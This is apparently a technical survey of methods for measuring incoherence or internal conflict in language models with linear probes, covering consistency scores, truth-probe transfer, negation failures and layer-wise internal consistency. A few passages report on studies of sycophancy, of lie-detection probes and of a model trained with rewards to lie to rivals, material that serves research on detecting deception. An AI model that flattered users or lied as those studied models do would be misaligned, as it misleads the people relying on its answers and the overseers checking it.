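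It is harder to rule out that the probe detects hostile tone. Such a probe would separate safe from harmful statements accurately and give them opposite readings. Replacing "not" with "ttt" would leave the two statements in a pair with much the same tone, so the index would rise, as it did in the experiment. In this data the safe statement is always the acceptable one, so the scores can't distinguish a model that represents a stereotype as false from one that represents it as nasty. Testing pairs of statements about neutral facts, such as the capital of France, would distinguish them.

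### The two scores on simple numbers

Suppose for now that the "Yes" and "No" readings of each statement sum to 1, as the CCS loss encourages. In the first example that Sadiekh and colleagues give, the probe accepts both statements, with s₊ = 0.85 and h₊ = 0.88. The index is then

0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77

In their second example, the probe separates the statements, with s₊ = 0.92 and h₊ = 0.14, and the index is 0.20. Both results are sensible. But if all four readings are 0.5, the index is 0.5, so complete ignorance gets a much higher score than clear separation. This flaw arises because the index uses the same formula as the conflict mass with the careless conversion from the previous section.

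The flaw makes the published results ambiguous. Among layers of the larger models that separated the statements with at least 75 percent accuracy, the median index was 0.41. A layer could average 0.41 if every pair had readings of about 0.71 and 0.29, which would mean mild confidence and no contradiction. It could also average 0.41 if 61 percent of the pairs had readings of 0.95 and 0.05 and the other 39 percent had 0.95 for both statements. Both cases meet the accuracy requirement.

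A low index is also unreliable if the "Yes" and "No" readings don't sum to 1. Sadiekh and colleagues give a simulated case with no clear preference, where s₊ is 0, s₋ is 0.63, h₊ is 0.07 and h₋ is 0.21. Its index is 0.13, the lowest of their four examples, compared with 0.17 for the well-separated case. Low readings make the products in the index small, even when the readings are inconsistent with each other.

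Polar Consistency has a different problem, since it is 0 both for perfect coherence (1 and 0) and for total indifference (0.5 throughout). Its sign is also misleading. When the "Yes" and "No" readings of each statement sum to 1, the two differences in the sign factors are equal, so the score can't be negative and the formula shrinks to

PC = (s₊ + h₊ − 1)²

The contradictory readings of 0.85 and 0.88 therefore get a score of +0.53. Raising h₋ from 0.12 to 0.16, a negligible change, flips the sign and gives −0.50. Over many pairs, positive and negative scores can cancel, and the resulting mean near 0 looks like coherence. If both readings are exactly 0.88, both differences are 0 and so is the score.

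Both scores are easy to repair. The confidence-based conversion from the previous section fixes the Contradiction Index. Polar Consistency needs its sign factors removed, which leaves the CCS consistency loss applied to a statement and its opposite.

### Distance from coherence

Instead of inventing a formula for each kind of pair, one can ask how much the readings would have to change to obey the rules of probability. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define incoherence this way, as the distance from a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set. In the earlier example of 0.8 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation, the readings exceed 1 by 0.3 in total, and the nearest coherent pair takes half of that from each:

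(0.8, 0.5) → (0.65, 0.35)

distance = √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21

In general the distance is |p + q − 1| / √2, where p and q are the readings of the claim and its negation. Hess and Levine show that the CCS consistency loss is another form of this measure. The loss is twice the squared distance, so here it is 0.09.

The squared distance between the original and corrected readings is the amount by which the correction reduces their total squared error. Each reading's error is its difference from 1 if the sentence it scores is true, or from 0 if that sentence is false. For example, readings of 0.8 for a statement and 0.5 for its negation are corrected to 0.65 and 0.35. The total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.245 if the statement is true, and from 0.89 to 0.845 if it is false, a reduction of 0.045 in both cases. Hess and Levine cite a general theorem that, for many scoring rules, an incoherent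 forecast does worse than the nearest coherent forecast whatever the outcome.

The next table applies the measures to five pairs, again with "Yes" and "No" readings that sum to 1. The last column shows the conflict mass computed with the confidence-based conversion.

| Claim | Negation | Situation | Contradiction Index | Polar Consistency | Distance from coherence | Conflict mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
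| 0.92 | 0.14 | Clear separation | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Ignorance | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | One confident reading, one undecided | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.88 | Both accepted | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.12 | 0.15 | Both rejected | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

For a single pair, the distance is just the absolute difference from the previous section divided by √2. None of the measures distinguishes accepting both statements from rejecting both, so it helps to report the sign of p + q − 1 as well.

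The score also depends on the choice of distance. Hess and Levine discuss the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which weights changes near 0 and 1 more heavily. Moving a reading from 0.001 to 0.101 gives a divergence of about 0.37, while moving one from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.02. This weighting is reasonable if extreme readings are trustworthy, but an overconfident probe would get a high score because of its overconfidence. Squared distance is safer for uncalibrated probes.

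### More than two readings

The distance is most useful for larger sets of claims. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.3 to its negation, and also gives 0.7 to "The capital of France is New York" and 0.3 to its negation. Each pair sums to 1, so a score based only on negations would show no conflict. But France has only one capital, so the readings for the two statements can't sum to more than 1. The nearest coherent set has 0.5 everywhere, at a distance of 0.4.

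Hess and Levine also proposed using the distance across layers. One would fit a probe at each of several layers, apply all of them to several wordings of a claim and its negation, and compute how far their combined outputs are from any single coherent set. They suggest that a model's beliefs may come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, with each probe picking up one of them. A small distance would then be a sign that the model has a belief about the claim, even an uncertain one. A large distance could mean that it has none, or that the probes found the wrong heuristics. This remains a proposal, as the paper's illustration of its methods is about predicting masked letters and does not test probes on a language model.

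The joint distance can be high because a layer is incoherent or because the layers disagree. Suppose one layer gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation, while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each layer is coherent, but they contradict each other, and the joint distance is 0.8. If both layers instead give 0.9 to the claim and 0.9 to the negation, they agree but each breaks the negation rule, and the joint distance is again 0.8. A test should therefore report the distance within each layer separately from the disagreement between layers. Hess and Levine also intended the probes to minimise the joint distance in training, which would remove the conflict that a score is supposed to find, so probes used for measurement need separate training.

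Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured a distance from coherence on the hidden states of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They mainly study stability, which is how often a claim that the model treats as true stays above a threshold when one adds another claim that the model doesn't reject. They estimate this by probing sentences of the form "Given x, P".

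Their probes choose among "true", "false" and "neither". "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". For each pair of claims, P and x, they collect nine probabilities, three each for P, x and "Given x, P", and check them against the rules of a three-valued logic. Two of the rules are that "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be true than P alone, and that it counts as "neither" whenever x is false.

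At most 0.21 percent of the pairs were exactly coherent for any combination of model and subject, but the distances from coherence were small. The median adjustment per probability (a root-mean-square average) was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the meanings of words. On the same scale, the example of 0.8 and 0.5 needs an adjustment of 0.15.

These figures are limited evidence that the models are coherent, because they also depend on the probe and the subject. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for "Given x, P" on labels that follow the same three-valued logic as the test, so a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would automatically be coherent. A probe that gave one third to every option would also satisfy all the rules. The distance for cities may be small mostly because that subject is easy. When they switched to a simpler probe,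 Mass Mean, the departures from coherence grew, although the models were the same. They attribute this to the probe, which doesn't aim to produce calibrated probabilities for three classes.

Their behavioural test gives some independent support for the stability measure, but not for the coherence distance. They matched claims that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge the model three times. The less stable claims moved more in 30 of the 36 settings, but the 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11.

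### Negation in a model's outputs

The same test works on a model's outputs without any probe, so outputs are a useful comparison. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two models on 480 pairs of questions, such as whether a label applies to a text and whether it does not. Jev, a commercial model by TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, they used both the probability of "yes" or "no" as the first token of its answer and a probability that it wrote out. None of these three readouts uses hidden states.

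| Readout | Average gap between the sum and 1 | Average signed gap | Pairs with both accepted | Pairs with both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, returned probability | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |

The average gap for Qwen's first token is about as large as the gap for readings of 0.8 and 0.5 on a statement and its negation. The first-token readout tends to reject both statements, while the same model's written probabilities tend to accept both, with a gap less than half as large. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the readout rather than the model's underlying judgement. Probes are also readouts, so incoherence in their scores may have the same source.

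Two of their controls would work for any score of this kind. They asked Jev every question twice and estimated that random variation alone would produce a gap of about 0.013, far below the 0.064 they observed. They also compared the systems on question pairs where the two gave the first question similar probabilities, because readings near 0 or 1 leave less room for a gap. Jev's gap fell to 0.028 on those pairs while Qwen's first-token gap was still 0.257, so confidence doesn't explain the difference between the systems.

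Wording is harder to rule out. When Li and colleagues expressed the same negation as "either of the other two labels", Jev's answers changed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation gap. Some of what looks like a failure of logic may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing. A negation score should be reported alongside a paraphrase test of the same claim, to show how much the answers change with wording alone.

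### Why a coherent probe proves little

Using CCS to measure coherence is also circular, because training chooses weights that make the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1. The probe therefore looks coherent on the training questions whatever the model is like. The feature it finds may not be truth, because any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

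The proof uses an irrelevant feature, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two readings always sum to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. The smaller reading is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The probe is perfectly coherent and confident, even though its readings carry no information about which answer is correct.

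The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't establish whether training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained CCS probes on the hidden states of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. The training runs differed only in their starting weights, and many of them produced probes that identified the random word with 100 percent accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

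Subtracting the averages in step 3 doesn't prevent this. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the one between "Yes" and "No". CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, but it may be something else.

A low conflict score from a CCS probe on its own training questions is therefore not evidence that the model is coherent. That evidence has to come from claims the probe never saw, preferably using a logical relation that its training never rewarded. Polarity-Aware CCS partly does this, because it trains on "Yes" against "No" but scores one statement against another. Scoring rival answers, such as Paris and New York, would be a more demanding test.

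Interpreting the score also requires comparison with probes trained in other ways. A probe trained on true and false labels isn't directly trained to make the scores for a statement and its negation sum to 1, so its coherence is more informative. Its incoherence can still mislead, because some truth probes give reversed scores on negated sentences and would indicate a conflict that the model doesn't have. A probe with random weights, which Farquhar and colleagues used as a floor for accuracy, can show how much incoherence appears without training.

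The probes need calibrating before such a comparison, because the distance depends on the scale of their weights. Suppose a probe's weighted sum is 3 for both a claim and its negation. Both readings are then 0.95, and the distance from coherence is 0.64. Dividing all the weights by ten lowers both readings to 0.57 and the distance to 0.11, even though the probe still accepts both statements and the model hasn't changed. If several calibrated probes with different training give high scores to the same held-out claims, and paraphrasing the claims barely changes their readings, the model is a more likely source of the incoherence than any one probe. Whether a language model should have coherent probabilities is a separate question.

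## Comparing two probes on the same input

A conflict score can also compare two probes on a single statement, so that no negation is needed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train two probes on separate sets of labelled statements, for example one on geography and one on chemistry. Both should read the same token at the same layer, or differences between layers will get into the score.
2. Test each probe on statements from its own subject that it didn't see in training, and calibrate its probabilities there.
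3. Apply both probes to the hidden state of a new statement.
4. Compute a score from the two readings, such as the conflict mass.

Comparing two probes can reveal opposed readings of one claim only if both probes measure the same property. If two truth probes give confident, opposite readings of a claim, they can't both be right. But suppose one probe measures whether an act follows moral rules and the other measures whether it has good consequences. Lying to save a life breaks a rule against lying but has good consequences, so readings of 0.05 and 0.95 could both be correct. They would show that the case is a dilemma, but they wouldn't be evidence of contradictory beliefs.

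### Probes for duty and for consequences

Xu and colleagues, who introduced the weighted difference, used it on two probes of this second kind. They took their data from ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios sorted by ethical theory. They trained one probe on the scenarios for deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and the other on those for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. Both probes read hidden states about 90 percent of the way through the model, at layer 29 of 32 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and layer 72 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

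Xu and colleagues tested whether a model answers less consistently when the probes clash. They took one group of scenarios from the top quarter of conflict scores and another from the bottom quarter. The model answered each scenario ten times at a temperature of 1.2, which makes sampling more random than usual. They then computed its choice entropy, the entropy of its choices between options A and B, which is highest when the ten answers split evenly.

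| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation of conflict with choice entropy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks that cast doubt on the score. They reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, and the probes' outputs on the two versions correlated only weakly. They also tried steering, adding a probe's direction to the hidden states while the model runs, which changed how often the model preferred option A to option B but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. They had not controlled for difficulty, and a preliminary analysis suggested that complex or ambiguous scenarios may raise both the conflict score and the entropy. A partial correlation could test this, but they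 left it for future work.

Even without these checks, the correlations would be modest, accounting for 8 to 13 percent of the variance in choice entropy. They are probably also higher than they would be across all scenarios, because leaving out the middle half of the scores tends to inflate a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, removing scenarios without valid choices reduced the sample from 200 to 62, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that fewer than 5 percent of responses lacked a clear choice.

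The two probes are also trained on different kinds of labels. Each utilitarian item shows two scenarios in random order, and the label records whether A or B is more pleasant. Each deontological item shows a single scenario with an excuse, and the label records whether the scenario should occur. A reading of 0.9 therefore means "A is more pleasant" for one probe and something like "this is permissible" for the other, so the difference between the readings has no clear meaning. The A/B labels may also explain why steering along a direction learned from them shifted the preference between A and B.

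Every ETHICS scenario belongs to one theory, so at least one of the two probes is applied to a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on. In Xu and colleagues' transfer tests on Llama-3.3-70B, at 65 percent depth, a deontology probe was right on 67 percent of the virtue scenarios, and a commonsense morality probe was right on 51 percent of the justice scenarios, which is about chance. The probes' confidence stayed high, with gaps of more than 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. A high conflict score could therefore arise when one probe is accurate and the other is confident but unreliable.

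### How far truth probes agree

Truth probes all nominally measure the same property, but whether two of them can be compared depends on how well each works outside its own training data. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, which for a truth probe is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

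Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained a probe on each of seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and results for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were similar. Probes transferred among three sets that test factual recall (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), but the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer to the other sets.

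To find out why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity of two probes is 1 if their weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs scored below 0.5, while TriviaQA and NQ scored above 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. When each probe could use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state, most pairs had less than 15 percent of those numbers in common.

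More varied training data didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and a system that routed each input to one of 16 small networks did no better. On an unseen task, the ordinary probe accepted 34 percent of the wrong answers on average, and 69 percent or more in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter threshold designed for new tasks reduced the average to 9 percent, but the probe then accepted only 24 percent of the correct answers.

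The failed transfers are good evidence that the probes don't measure one common property. The cosines are weaker evidence, and "orthogonal" is too strong a word for them. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so directions with a cosine of 0.4 would be considerably similar. Probes that ought to be interchangeable can also have low cosines. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes for toxic comments, each trained on a different 500 comments from the same data set, had an average cosine of only 0.25.

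Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain how such probes can still agree. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in their data lay in fewer than 100 to 200 of them. Plain cosine counts every dimension equally, including the thousands in which the hidden states barely differ and in which a probe's weights hardly affect its output. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

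cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) × √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. One probe has weights (1, 5) and another has (1, −5). Their cosine is −0.92, which makes them look like near opposites. Weighting each dimension by its variance raises the cosine to 0.995, because the second dimension varies too little for its weights to matter. The two probes would rank almost any set of statements the same way.

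This weighted cosine almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would do on another domain (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain cosine). It equals the ordinary correlation between the two probes' weighted sums over the test data, so it can be computed without labels by applying both probes to the same inputs. That makes it a useful preliminary check. If two probes' outputs barely correlate across a domain, they are measuring different things there, and their disagreement on one claim is weak evidence of internal conflict.

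Ying and colleagues are more optimistic than Azizian and colleagues about truth probes in general. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. For example, the probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although its plain cosine similarity with the probe trained on empirical facts was near 0.

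The probes did worse on two kinds of lying, scoring only about 0.55. One was sycophancy, where the model abandons its earlier answer for one proposed by a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the instruction. A probe trained on the second kind scored 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance, as expected when true statements are labeled as lies in training. Pairing this probe with an ordinary truth probe would repeat the mistake of comparing duty with consequences.

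Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that models have some directions that track truth in general and others that track it in one domain, and that a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of both. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks fell only slightly short of the specialised ones. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because in both, a probe worked where its training data had covered the domain, but success on some domains did not guarantee success on a new one.

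Agreement between probes also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A conflict score that compares a factual probe with a sycophancy probe would therefore probably be higher for the chat models. The increase could come from how chat training rearranges the hidden states rather than from more contradictory beliefs.

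### Why some probes read negated sentences backwards

Truth probes mislead most clearly on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

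| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Four types of probe gave similar results in all models but the weakest. Bao and colleagues infer from this that more capable models represent truth more consistently and that earlier failures came from the models. They also ruled out the possibility that the probes had found a truth direction where none existed. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 in the real model. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would beat the 0.5 expected by chance and still be useless for a conflict score.

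They also read each model at only one layer, and the choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers onwards handled negation well.

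A probe that had learned whether the city and the country belong together would give high readings to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", although only one is true. Poulis and colleagues compared how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that reverses had a share of about 0.38 and the other about 0.1. At layer 12 each had about 0.33, and in deeper layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. Bao and colleagues read their 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to this crossover, which may be why they got four topics out of six.

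Suppose we compare two probes at layer 7, one trained on affirmative sentences and the other on both affirmative and negated ones. For "Paris is not in France", the first might give 0.95 and the second 0.05, which is a conflict mass of 0.81. The model may still have no internal conflict. At that depth it probably hasn't finished combining "not" with the rest of the sentence, and the first probe's score reflects the truth of "Paris is in France" rather than of the whole sentence.

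Poulis and colleagues found other changes that make a truth probe fail. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, probes trained on the new prompts were almost orthogonal to the original probes in many layers. This comparison uses only a plain cosine, but the original probes also lost accuracy on the new prompts, sharply at some layers. Making the task harder had a similar effect. At layer 25, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82.

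### Two perfect probes with opposite verdicts

Testing each probe on its own domain, as in step 2, doesn't catch these failures. Jayabahu (2026) shows why with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell this value to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite value to a rival. The secret value and the prescribed answer are always identical with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on allies may have learned either one.

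In Llama-3.1-8B, one such probe was trained with the same version of the instructions as the test, and another with a different version. Both classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, they had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986, so they ranked the trials in nearly opposite orders. Someone who assumed that both probes measured truth would infer a severe internal conflict. A simpler explanation is that one probe tracked the secret value and the other tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, in which case both readings could be accurate.

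Training the probe on allies and rivals together removes the ambiguity. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the average AUROC rose from 0.006 to 1.000. Jayabahu notes that the second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain. The secret value also appears in the prompt, so the probe could be detecting a copy of it. The game is far simpler than a question about the world, but the ambiguity can arise wherever two properties always coincide in the training data.

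Probes for other properties have failed in similar ways. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most published lie-detection probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on one test, but all except one fell below chance on another that controlled for whether the model was complying with its instructions. The drop is often smaller. *Latent Undertow* (2026) left out each of 29 data sets in turn when training probes to detect intent. The best type of probe averaged 0.918 on unseen data sets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. An AUROC of 0.918 would be respectable for a single detector, but it is a problem for a conflict score because the score singles out the inputs on which one of the probes is likely to be wrong.

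### Telling probe errors from conflict

When two truth probes disagree about a statement, one of them is wrong. The error may come from the model, or the probe may have failed to transfer to that input. Even accurate probes will often disagree when there is no conflict in the model. If two probes are each right on 90 percent of statements and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18 percent (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At 99 percent accuracy, they will still disagree on about 2 percent. Probes that tend to make the same errors will disagree less often, but comparing them cannot reveal the errors they share.

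Retraining a probe is the easiest way to check how much its scores depend on the accidents of one training run. For the usual linear probe, this requires resampling the training statements as well as changing the random seed, because regularised logistic regression has a single best solution and a new seed alone will give nearly the same weights. When Xu and colleagues did this five times for Llama-3.3-70B, the conflict scores from different runs had a correlation of about 0.76, so the ranking of scenarios was fairly stable. However, the set of scenarios in the lowest-scoring quarter was not stable. Of all the scenarios that fell in that quarter in either of two runs, only about 29% did so in both, so more than half of one run's low-conflict group dropped out in another. Nearly half of all scenarios had a score of zero, so tiny differences probably decided which ones landed in the lowest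 quarter.

A useful baseline for the score between two different probes is the score between two retrained copies of the same probe. If the copies oppose each other on a claim as strongly as the different probes do, the disagreement is noise. But retraining can't detect an error that every copy shares. For example, all copies of an early-layer probe trained on affirmative sentences would make the same mistakes with "not". *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that results varied more between seeds when the test data were less like the training data, but the overall pattern of decline was the same for every seed.

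Easy, known facts can reveal such shared errors. The researcher collects statements that the model judges correctly in several wordings, where a real conflict is unlikely, and measures how often the probes still give opposite results. If this happens on 6 percent of these facts and 7 percent of the questions under study, nearly all the apparent conflict is probably probe error. The easy facts need the same format as the questions under study, including the same instructions and a similar share of negations. They can still understate the error, because probes tend to do worse on harder tasks, as with the five cities.

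The most important safeguard is to use only probes that pass validation on the target domain, which requires some labelled examples from it. These should include cases where truth doesn't match other features the probe might be detecting, such as negated sentences, unpopular truths and prompts that ask for a false answer. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks examples, so the probe's probabilities also need calibrating on the same examples.

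Reversing the output of a probe with an AUROC near 0 can cause errors in other situations. In Jayabahu's game, it would have raised the AUROC from 0.080 to 0.920, but the reversed probe would have been wrong with allies, whom the original had classified perfectly. It is safer to discard the probe or retrain it on examples from both situations. Without labelled examples from the target domain, disagreement between two probes can still help identify claims for closer study, but it shouldn't count as a measurement of conflict in the model.

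## Comparing the layers of one model

Comparing a model's layers gives many readings of one input without a second set of training statements. A model with 32 layers produces 32 hidden states for each token, and a researcher can compare any of them with the last. Some measures decode an answer at each layer and compare the answers, while others compare the hidden states as vectors. Comparing answers can show that layer 20 favours "Paris" and the last layer favours "New York". Comparing vectors shows only that the hidden states at those layers differ.

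### Counting the layers that agree with the answer

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, introduced internal consistency, the share of a model's earlier layers that favour the same answer as the last layer. They applied it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. All their questions had the answer "True" or "False", so that one token was enough to identify the answer. The calculation has five steps:

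1. At the position where the model gives its answer, apply the logit lens to every layer and record the probabilities of "True" and "False".
2. Divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two, so that other words don't count.
3. For each layer, find the median of this share over all the questions in the data set.
4. Count the layer's latent prediction as "True" if its share is at or above that median, and as "False" if it is below.
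5. Divide the number of intermediate layers that agree with the last layer by the number of intermediate layers.

The median corrects for the logit lens, which can make a layer look heavily biased towards one answer. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, the penultimate layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of more than 90 percent whatever the context. Without the correction, that layer would seem to support every answer of "True" and oppose every answer of "False".

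Suppose a small model has six intermediate layers and answers "False". The numbers below are invented.

| Intermediate layer | Share for "True" | Median share for that layer | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | True |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | False |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.48 | False |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | False |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.60 | False |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.95 | False |

Only layer 1 disagrees, so the internal consistency is 5/6, or 0.83. Subtracting this from 1 gives a conflict score of 0.17. Without the correction, layer 6 would also count as disagreeing, and the conflict score would double to 0.33.

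The correction makes every layer predict "True" for about half the questions, which is appropriate only if about half the answers are "True", as in the data that Xie and colleagues balanced for this purpose. A layer that carries no information about the answer is still assigned a prediction, which will disagree with the last layer's about half the time.

Counting votes also ignores confidence, so the score fails the basic requirement of separating contradiction from ignorance. Layer 1 in the example barely favours "True", but it counts as much as a layer with a share of 0.99. If all six layers were that close to even, their votes would be close to random and the conflict score would average about 0.5, three times the score when only one layer confidently contradicts the answer.

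One way to remove a layer's bias while keeping the probabilities is to shift its readings so that their median is 0.5. The researcher applies the shift to the weighted sums, before the function σ turns them into probabilities, and then computes the conflict mass between each layer and the last. For layer 6, a reading of 0.92 corresponds to a sum of 2.44 and the median of 0.95 to a sum of 2.94. The difference is −0.50, which σ turns into a corrected reading of 0.38, a weak preference for "False". The shift doesn't calibrate the readings, so the layers still need the same calibration as probes.

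### What internal consistency predicts

Xie and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8×7B on logic puzzles from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, questions about coins that people flip or leave alone, and a reading test called BoolQ. They used 2,474 questions from BoolQ and 500 from each of the other three sets. On average across all models and data sets, wrong answers had lower internal consistency than right ones.

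In one example, Xie and colleagues give Mistral-7B a puzzle about whether a creature called Polly is amenable. One sampled chain of reasoning follows the premises to the correct answer, "False", and has an internal consistency of 0.875. Another contains the step "Jompuses are impuses", which is not among the premises, and ends in "True" with an internal consistency of 0.656. The lower score may reflect a real clash between the premises in the prompt and the false step the model wrote. But they chose the chains with the highest and lowest scores for the example, so it can't show how typical the pattern is.

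They also used the score to improve answers. The baseline, self-consistency, samples 40 chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Their version adds up the internal consistency of the chains behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A competing version weights each chain by the gap in output probability between its two most likely answer tokens, so it needs no data from intermediate layers. The table gives the average accuracy over the four data sets, in percent.

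| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted by output gap | Weighted by internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

Xie and colleagues report that weighting by internal consistency gains 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single answer, but much of that comes from sampling 40 chains. The weighting adds 0.6 to 1.7 points over a plain majority vote, and 0.2 to 1.2 points over using the output gap. With a prompting style that splits the question into simpler ones, the output gap did slightly better in three of the four models. Intermediate layers therefore contain some information about errors, but not much more than the output probabilities provide.

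Giving the layers different weights, chosen on 500 held-out questions per data set, raised the averages in the table by a further 0.5 to 1.4 points. Weights chosen on PrOntoQA worked almost as well on the other sets. Layers evidently differ in how much their agreement matters, but choosing weights to improve accuracy makes the score an error detector and a less direct measure of conflict.

Scores from different prompts are hard to compare. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered internal consistency, although it generally made the answers more accurate. Someone comparing prompts with and without chain of thought could conclude that written reasoning causes conflict, when the layers may just have more text to process.

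### Distances between hidden states

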